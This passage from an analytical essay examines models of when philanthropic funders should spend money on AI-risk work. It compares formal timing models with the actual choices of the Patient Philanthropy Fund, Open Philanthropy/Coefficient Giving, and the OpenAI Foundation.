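Only some models hide their assumptions. Cotton-Barratt multiplied two or three ratios and asked colleagues for the values, which is close to the procedure Pindyck recommends. But Pindyck hoped experts would roughly agree on such numbers, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed enough to reverse the answer. Cook and Corlouer published their code and urged readers to enter their own inputs, but doing so doesn't change the form of the model's equations.

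Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes itself as an integrated assessment model of AI automation, could introduce the same problem in another way. It estimates the share of work that AI can do from computing power, and then estimates economic output from that share. *GATE* acknowledges that it omits the supply of data and reduces all progress in algorithms to a single dimension. A funder who took her timeline from it would also be relying on those simplifications.

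Metcalf and Stock's argument from necessity also applies to funders. Every foundation has a spending rate, even though no court requires it to justify that rate. A foundation that ignores the models is still acting on some belief about when money will do the most good.

### What working through the equations adds

If a model only restated its authors' beliefs, it would never surprise them. Cook and Corlouer expected faster spending when research is highly parallel, but not when it is highly serial, and in their model both speed it up. Their research equation explains part of this. If research starts from nothing and doesn't lose value, R′ = x^a · R^b adds up to

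R = ((1 − b) × Z)^(1/(1 − b))

where Z is the sum of x^a over all years so far. For serial research, with b at −0.5, R grows as Z to the power of two thirds, so serial research is a further form of diminishing returns. For parallel research, with b at 0.5, R grows as Z².

To test whether the surprising result holds under a different success curve, suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving at an early date and otherwise arrives late, savings double between the two dates, and the research exponent is 0.3. The first two rows show how much of her money the funder should spend before the early date. The last row gives Cook and Corlouer's published result.

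| How success depends on research | Highly serial | Neither | Highly parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 64% | 61% | 52% |
| Logarithmically | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| S-shaped curve | faster | baseline | faster |

The surprising result shrinks or disappears, but it doesn't reverse. With a logarithm, b changes the payoffs of all schedules but not their ranking. The result the researchers expected is the fragile one. When success is proportional to research, parallel research is a reason to save, because a large stock late on is worth much more.

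A model can also show that someone's beliefs conflict. Suppose a funder spends 3% of her capital a year, gives AI an even chance of arriving within ten years, and accepts Cook's long-run return and discount. The formula for the best spending rate then gives at least 8.9% for any exponent between 0 and 1. Diminishing returns to the total stock of research would raise the rate, but an S-shaped curve could lower it, so the conflict doesn't hold for every functional form. To defend spending 3% without changing her other inputs, she would have to argue either that success is almost impossible until research has built up for many years, or that something outside the model makes it unwise to spend more now.

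Working through a model can also show which disagreements matter. In Gan's work on whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety, the assumed risk of catastrophe didn't affect the funding threshold. Two people can therefore disagree about the danger and still agree about which of the two should give up computing power. The threshold also changed relatively little when he modeled the hazard differently, but it depends heavily on the curve he assumes for the value of customer services.

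### The objection that faster spending would do harm

A reader of Cook and Corlouer's essay on the EA Forum thought it would be remarkable if a change as simple as spending faster made the whole movement's work 5 to 35% more valuable. But the reader also felt that lowering the bar for grants that much would clearly be a terrible idea, concluded that some part of the model had to be wrong, and asked which part.

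The discussion turned up two candidates. One is that good projects may run out. In the model, each extra dollar buys less research than the one before, but always some. With an exponent of 0.3, the last dollar of a $1.4 billion yearly budget still buys 17% as much as the last dollar of a $110 million budget. If only $200 million of worthwhile projects existed each year, a funder with $4 billion should spend about 5% in the first year in every cell of the grid, instead of between 5% and 35%.

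Such a limit may not be permanent, since a funder can pay people to start new organisations and assess more grants. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered to find grants for outside donors that were better than its own marginal grants, which suggests that good projects hadn't run out by then. If projects are the bottleneck, the model's case for hurrying is better read as a case for creating more projects.

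The other candidate is reputation. The reader worried that the movement would become known for ridiculous extravagance, which could make extra spending harmful and not just wasteful. Suppose each dollar spent drives away k dollars that other people would have given. The best spending rate is then the earlier formula divided by 1 + k. To bring 9.1% down to 4.2%, roughly what the movement was spending without FTX, k would have to be about 1.2. That seems high for an ordinary research grant, but perhaps not for a conspicuously lavish one. The calculation leaves out lost trust among officials and AI companies, which is harder to replace than lost donations.

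Cook and Corlouer mention another possible harm, which is that heavy spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in its capabilities. They expected the links between safety work and capabilities to have little effect on balance, but they can't test this with their model because its timeline is fixed.

The reader offered no evidence that spending was close to any of these limits, and a strong intuition isn't enough to reject a conclusion. But the objection is a good reason to distrust the highest rates, which would have required the largest and fastest expansion.

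### A test for any conclusion

A reader can test a conclusion about timing by replacing the success curve with a straight line or a logarithm, and by moving each input to both ends of its plausible range, alone and together with others. If the conclusion follows before she enters any numbers but disappears when she changes an equation, it comes only from the choice of equations. If it reverses when she varies the inputs within their ranges, it depends on their values, so it matters who supplied them.

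| Conclusion | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected early scenarios deserve extra weight | form | returns that don't diminish |
| Spend at least something every year | form | projects with a minimum size |
| Richer funders should spend a larger share | form | success proportional to research |
| AI-soon work is worth more than AI-later work | a number | at Cotton-Barratt's medians, an exponent above 0.52 |
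| Spend more than 4.2% a year | a number | a high return on savings with a low discount |
| Weaker diminishing returns call for faster spending | a number | in the simple formula, savings that earn more than h + d |
| Outcomes that nobody can change don't affect the schedule | neither | a goal other than maximising the chance of success |
| Earlier AI calls for faster spending | neither, with rare exceptions | almost no chance of success if AI comes early |

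Metcalf and Stock draw the same kind of distinction in climate economics. They note that the details of a well-known theorem about catastrophic warming depend on the equations, but the broader point that cautious people should pay a lot for insurance does not.

The last row of the table is the most useful to a funder. In the simple formula, a higher yearly chance of AI raises the best spending rate whatever the other inputs are. The same is true throughout Cook and Corlouer's grid, and the exception they found outside it requires an unusual combination of inputs. A more ordinary reason for a funder not to spend faster is that she has already paid for every good project she can find, and changing her timeline wouldn't alter that.

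## What funders decided and whether the models influenced them

The fund with the best-documented link to a timing model has made about $10,000 in grants. It is based on patient philanthropy, the idea that some donors should invest their money for decades or even centuries and spend it when it will do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* starts from compound growth, which at 5% a year turns $1,000 into about $17 million in two centuries.

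Growth alone isn't a good enough reason to wait, because problems can also become more expensive to solve. Trammell's argument also depends on what other donors do. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell considers a donor who shares a cause with less patient people and must allow for their reactions. Earlier models of shared causes assumed that all donors were equally patient, so they left out the split Trammell described in 2021, in which patient donors save while the others spend.

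### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their profits to charity. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Trammell's research inspired the organisation's work on patient giving. Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a senior researcher there, led that work and the creation of the fund. Cook and Corlouer cite his 2020 report for the argument that low discount rates favour investing now and spending more later. Trammell sits on the fund's management committee, which makes it unusually easy to trace how the theory influenced funding.

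The Patient Philanthropy Fund is small. It launched in 2021 with $1 million after nearly two years of preparation, according to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, and now holds about $3.25 million. The announcement describes a plan for the fund to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. To reach $10 million by 2031, it would have to grow by about 25% a year. With a 5% return and no new donations, it would have $4.1 million.

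Each year the committee makes one small grant to keep in practice. It gave $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR for measuring how fast AI is advancing, and was less than 0.2% of the fund's current balance. Founders Pledge describes the rest as an emergency fund for humanity, for use when an exceptional need or opportunity appears.

The committee can release the money at any time, so it doesn't have to wait a century. If its members thought transformative AI was close, they could spend everything next year. But they would have to recognise the moment and quickly find good uses for the money, which is the same difficulty a funder has with a fire alarm. Ord's forecast gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before the fund's tenth anniversary.

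*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects to patient giving on behalf of the people who would otherwise get the money. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today and they invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. The recipients could therefore choose to wait themselves, and if they would rather spend the money now, it's hard to see why a donor should overrule them. This is a strong objection to delaying cash transfers, but a weaker one to a fund for future generations, because nobody can give money to people who don't exist yet.

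Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends places to give, used to recommend the fund but no longer does. Its *Founders Pledge: Patient Philanthropy Fund* explains that the organisation now lists only programmes backed by evaluators it has investigated and chosen to rely on. This change in procedure gives little evidence for or against waiting.

### Spending rates in 2021 and 2022

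Most donors who cared about existential risk were already spending slowly when the fund began. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the money committed to effective altruism at $46.1 billion and yearly giving at $420 million. It called this just over 1% of the total, though these figures give 0.9%. A year later, Cook and Corlouer made narrower estimates for AI risk by guessing what share of each funder's capital was meant for it.

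| Donors | Giving a year | Capital | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of effective altruism, 2021 | $420 million | $46.1 billion | 0.9% |
| The same, leaving out FTX's capital | $420 million | $29.6 billion | 1.4% |
| Open Philanthropy, AI risk | $80 million | a sixth of $17.8 billion | 2.7% |
| FTX Future Fund, AI risk | $31 million | a tenth of $16.6 billion | 1.9% |

The 2021 estimate divides $420 million in giving by $46.1 billion in wealth, but the two figures cover different periods. The $420 million was estimated in early 2020, largely from Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019, while the $46.1 billion includes the value of FTX in July 2021. FTX's founders had given only a few million dollars a year by then, and their holdings were hard to sell. 80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value and that the wealth total could be off by $10 billion.

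The rates for AI risk depend on the guessed shares. If Open Philanthropy had set aside a third of its capital for AI instead of a sixth, its rate would have been 1.3%. Cook and Corlouer call their figure an upper limit because they assumed that at least a sixth was for AI. (They report 2.6%, slightly below what their own inputs give.)

At a 2020 meeting of leaders in effective altruism, the median view was that donors should give away 3% of their capital a year. That would have been about $1.4 billion in 2021, more than three times what they were giving. 80,000 Hours took the gap as a reason to lean slightly more towards giving now, but called the argument fairly weak by itself, since the quality of available grants also matters.

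Open Philanthropy's grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017. It then deliberately held them roughly steady for several years while it evaluated its progress and hired staff.

### Coefficient Giving's increase

Coefficient Giving has sped up its funding a great deal since changing its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

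These are promises, and grantees will spend some of the money over several years. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, for example, and $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. If every grant lasted three years and grantees spent the money evenly, the commitments from 2024 to 2026 would pay for about $500 million of work in 2026.

A spending rate also can't be calculated from the totals, because Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much of its partners' capital is for AI. A billion dollars a year is 5% of $20 billion, or 12% of $8.3 billion. Cook and Corlouer recommend each of these rates for some combination of timelines and difficulty.

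Emily Oehlsen, the Coefficient Giving president who leads this work, gives three main reasons for going faster. Each has a rough equivalent in the models.

| Stated reason | Closest model input | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may come within a few years | Timeline distribution | Faster spending, with rare exceptions |
| Many new donors may soon arrive | Future spending by others | Depends on whether early work competes with theirs or prepares for it |
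| Organisations need time to hire and plan | Delay between a grant and its results | Missing from Cook and Corlouer's model |

Oehlsen's own timelines have shortened because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI systems that write software, AI companies' revenue, and her daily use of AI. She remains uncertain, and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. One of Coefficient Giving's teams plans specifically for AI arriving in the next few years, while the others divide their efforts across different possible dates. This is close to Ord's advice to specialise.

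She hopes that larger and stronger organisations will be able to use new donors' money well when it comes. Crowding isn't the main concern, because early grants of this kind become more valuable as later funding grows, just as early research does when a large programme can build on it.

The models probably handle the point about calendar time worst. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, money turns into research as soon as the funder spends it. But a group that can at most double its budget every year would need two years to grow from $10 million to $40 million. If its funder waits until 2028 to start expanding it, she can't buy the work that the larger group would have done that year, however much she has saved.

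These reasons don't all support each other. If AI arrives in 2028, much of the new money may come too late to be worth preparing for. If it arrives in 2045, organisations have plenty of time to grow. The combined case is strongest for dates in between, when the new donors have arrived but organisations that started late would still be small.

Oehlsen doesn't cite a formal timing model or give a probability, a discount rate or a target spending rate. Open Philanthropy didn't rely on a formal timing model either when it reviewed its work in 2024. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year and concluded that this was too slow. It blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and its disappointment with the results of earlier grants. It also thought it had been slow to notice that advances in AI were making technical research more productive.

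A model could have supported either waiting or spending sooner. Rising returns are a reason to wait, and Open Philanthropy did wait, but it thinks it waited too long. In early 2025 it said it was still undecided about whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, and that the answer depended in large part on whether it could find projects able to use the money well and quickly.

### Money that waits for staff

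Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, made the same point when he advertised for grantmakers on the EA Forum in May 2026. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if the team made one fewer hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

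The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier asked why charities short of grantmakers don't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to hand out millions of dollars, which he has sometimes done himself. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

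Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money because it wants funding from someone other than Coefficient Giving, or because its next project is worthwhile but falls below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to assess its renewal. He added that the new staff would probably spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. He also said that some generalist grantmakers had joined his team straight from university, but that he needed experienced managers before he could take on many more.

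Hiring more grantmakers would address only some of these reasons. They could clear the queue and reassess grantees more often, but they wouldn't make a project meet the funding bar or give an organisation a more independent source of money. So Alexander is probably right that simple rules could move some money faster. But his examples don't show that Coefficient Giving could spend another billion that way, since $10 million for each of the five would total $50 million.

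Projects have sometimes been scarce as well. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the organisation, agreed in an earlier discussion that a lack of grantmakers had held it back, but he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* describes a different time and reports, mostly from word of mouth, that grantmakers who had long lacked good projects suddenly had more than they could pay for. A model with constant returns to spending does not capture these changes.

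To see how much a staff limit can matter, suppose a funder has $4 billion earning 10% a year, and the best spending rate according to a model is 35% of her capital a year. She has ten grantmakers who can each grant $30 million a year, and she can increase their number by half every year.

| Year | Most her staff can grant | Capital at the start of the year | Highest feasible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
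| 1 | $300 million | $4.0 billion | 7.5% |
| 2 | $450 million | $4.1 billion | 11% |
| 3 | $675 million | $4.0 billion | 17% |
| 4 | $1.0 billion | $3.6 billion | 28% |
| 5 | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion | 35%, as recommended |

Her spending averages 16% over the first four years, less than half the recommended rate, even though she wants to spend as fast as the model advises. Her most urgent decision is how many grantmakers to hire, and Cook and Corlouer's model has no input for that. She could also ask each grantmaker to give out more money. Coefficient Giving has done this by making larger grants and simplifying its approval process, so that a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the main investigator's. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

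The loss from lacking a grantmaker depends on how long the shortage lasts. If a funder holds $50 million for one year, earns 5% on it, and AI has a 7% chance of arriving in that time, the expected loss is only about $1 million. But if the funder is still short of staff the next year, it will have that year's grants to make as well, so the held money will be delayed again. In a lasting shortage, hiring one grantmaker lets the funder spend money that it might otherwise never spend before AI arrives.

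### The OpenAI Foundation and AI fortunes

The shortage of grantmakers could soon get worse. In July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic hold perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* reports that he thought it "not a crazy assumption" that they would spend around 10% a year, or $40 billion. He stressed that the range of possible amounts was wide, because the money depends on the value of two companies.

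The political theorist Rob Reich, who was on stage with him, thought the estimate might be far too high or far too low. Wealthy people have tended to give about 1 to 1.5% a year, which on $400 billion would be $4 to $6 billion. A private foundation has to pay out 5% a year, which would be $20 billion, but many donors may instead use donor-advised funds, which give them the full tax benefit at once and set no deadline for passing the money on. But people who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years have good reason to spend far more before then.

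Donors may spend much of this money on causes other than AI risk. If 5% went to AI risk, Reich's low figure would add $200 million a year and Berger's would add $2 billion, compared with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. The expected donations could therefore add modestly to the total or triple it. They may also arrive sooner than seemed likely in July. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

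The OpenAI Foundation accounts for roughly half of Berger's total. It has promised to give away $25 billion without saying by when, and planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026. One writer on the EA Forum called this far too little for an organisation that owned more than $150 billion of OpenAI's shares and expected superhuman AI soon. He wanted it to give the $25 billion within two years, and defended a pace of $20 billion a year. He argued that the foundation can easily afford to give more if OpenAI merely keeps growing, and that it will be immensely rich but no longer needed if OpenAI builds transformative AI.

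A commenter replied that waiting would be better in the second case, since most charities would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The writer answered that the foundation would struggle to spend even a fraction of its present wealth well, and that $15 trillion would be far harder to spend.

They are really disagreeing about how fast returns diminish. Suppose money grows by a factor g, has a chance q of still being useful later, and buys research with exponent a in each period. The best share to spend now is

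1 / (1 + (q × g^a)^(1/(1 − a)))

With hundredfold growth and Cook's exponent of 0.3, the foundation should spend 12% of its $150 billion now, even if it is sure the money will still be useful in six years. That is $18 billion, close to the writer's figure. If there is only an even chance of that, it should spend 27%, or $41 billion. But at an exponent of 0.6, the top of Cook's range, the shares fall to 0.1% and 0.6%. The larger share is about $840 million, a little less than the foundation planned to give in 2026. Nobody in the discussion mentioned the exponent, though knowing its value could settle most of the argument.

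Another commenter thought the foundation couldn't responsibly move that fast. Coefficient Giving took from 2014 to mid-2025 to direct its first $4 billion, so $1 billion is a lot for a new foundation. This commenter suggested a public plan to reach 5% of assets by 2028. Someone else pointed out that the board may not share Sam Altman's short timelines, in which case a slower pace could fit its beliefs. The writer thought only implausibly long timelines would justify the current pace.

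### Did the models change anyone's decisions?

The models could have changed what funders did. Alternatively, modellers and funders could both have reacted to the same forecasts, or funders could have used the models to defend choices they had already made.

Founders Pledge says Trammell's research inspired its own research for the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Patient philanthropy does not seem to explain why Open Philanthropy kept its giving flat for years. That pause in growth began in 2017, three years before *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, and 80,000 Hours attributes it to staffing and evaluation.

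AI grants seem to have grown more because funders were responding to the same events as the modellers than because the models influenced them. Cook and Corlouer urged faster spending in October 2022, but Open Philanthropy later judged that its spending had still been too slow in 2024. Its largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, after it had hired more people and after the advances in AI that Oehlsen says shortened her timelines. Funders also had some influence on the models, because Cook and Corlouer took their figures for past spending from Open Philanthropy's grants.

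A funder can also arrive at a spending rate like Cook and Corlouer's for reasons unrelated to AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money Good Ventures gives away, want to donate all of it within their lifetimes. If $22.5 billion earns 5% a year and has to last 40 years, they can give $1.3 billion a year, or 5.8% of the starting amount, which is above Cook and Corlouer's minimum of 5%.

Private influence is harder to rule out. Founders Pledge lists Max Daniel, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, alongside Trammell on its fund's committee, so people at Open Philanthropy surely knew about this research. They may have discussed it without citing it.

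There is less reason to think that funders used the models to justify decisions they had already made. Cook and Corlouer's essay would have been an obvious source for anyone defending a sixfold increase in grants, and Oehlsen didn't use it. Better evidence of a model's influence would be a decision that went against what the timelines seem to suggest, such as a funder expecting AI soon but saving her money in case it arrives late, as Cook and Corlouer's model occasionally recommends. No large funder seems to have announced such a plan.
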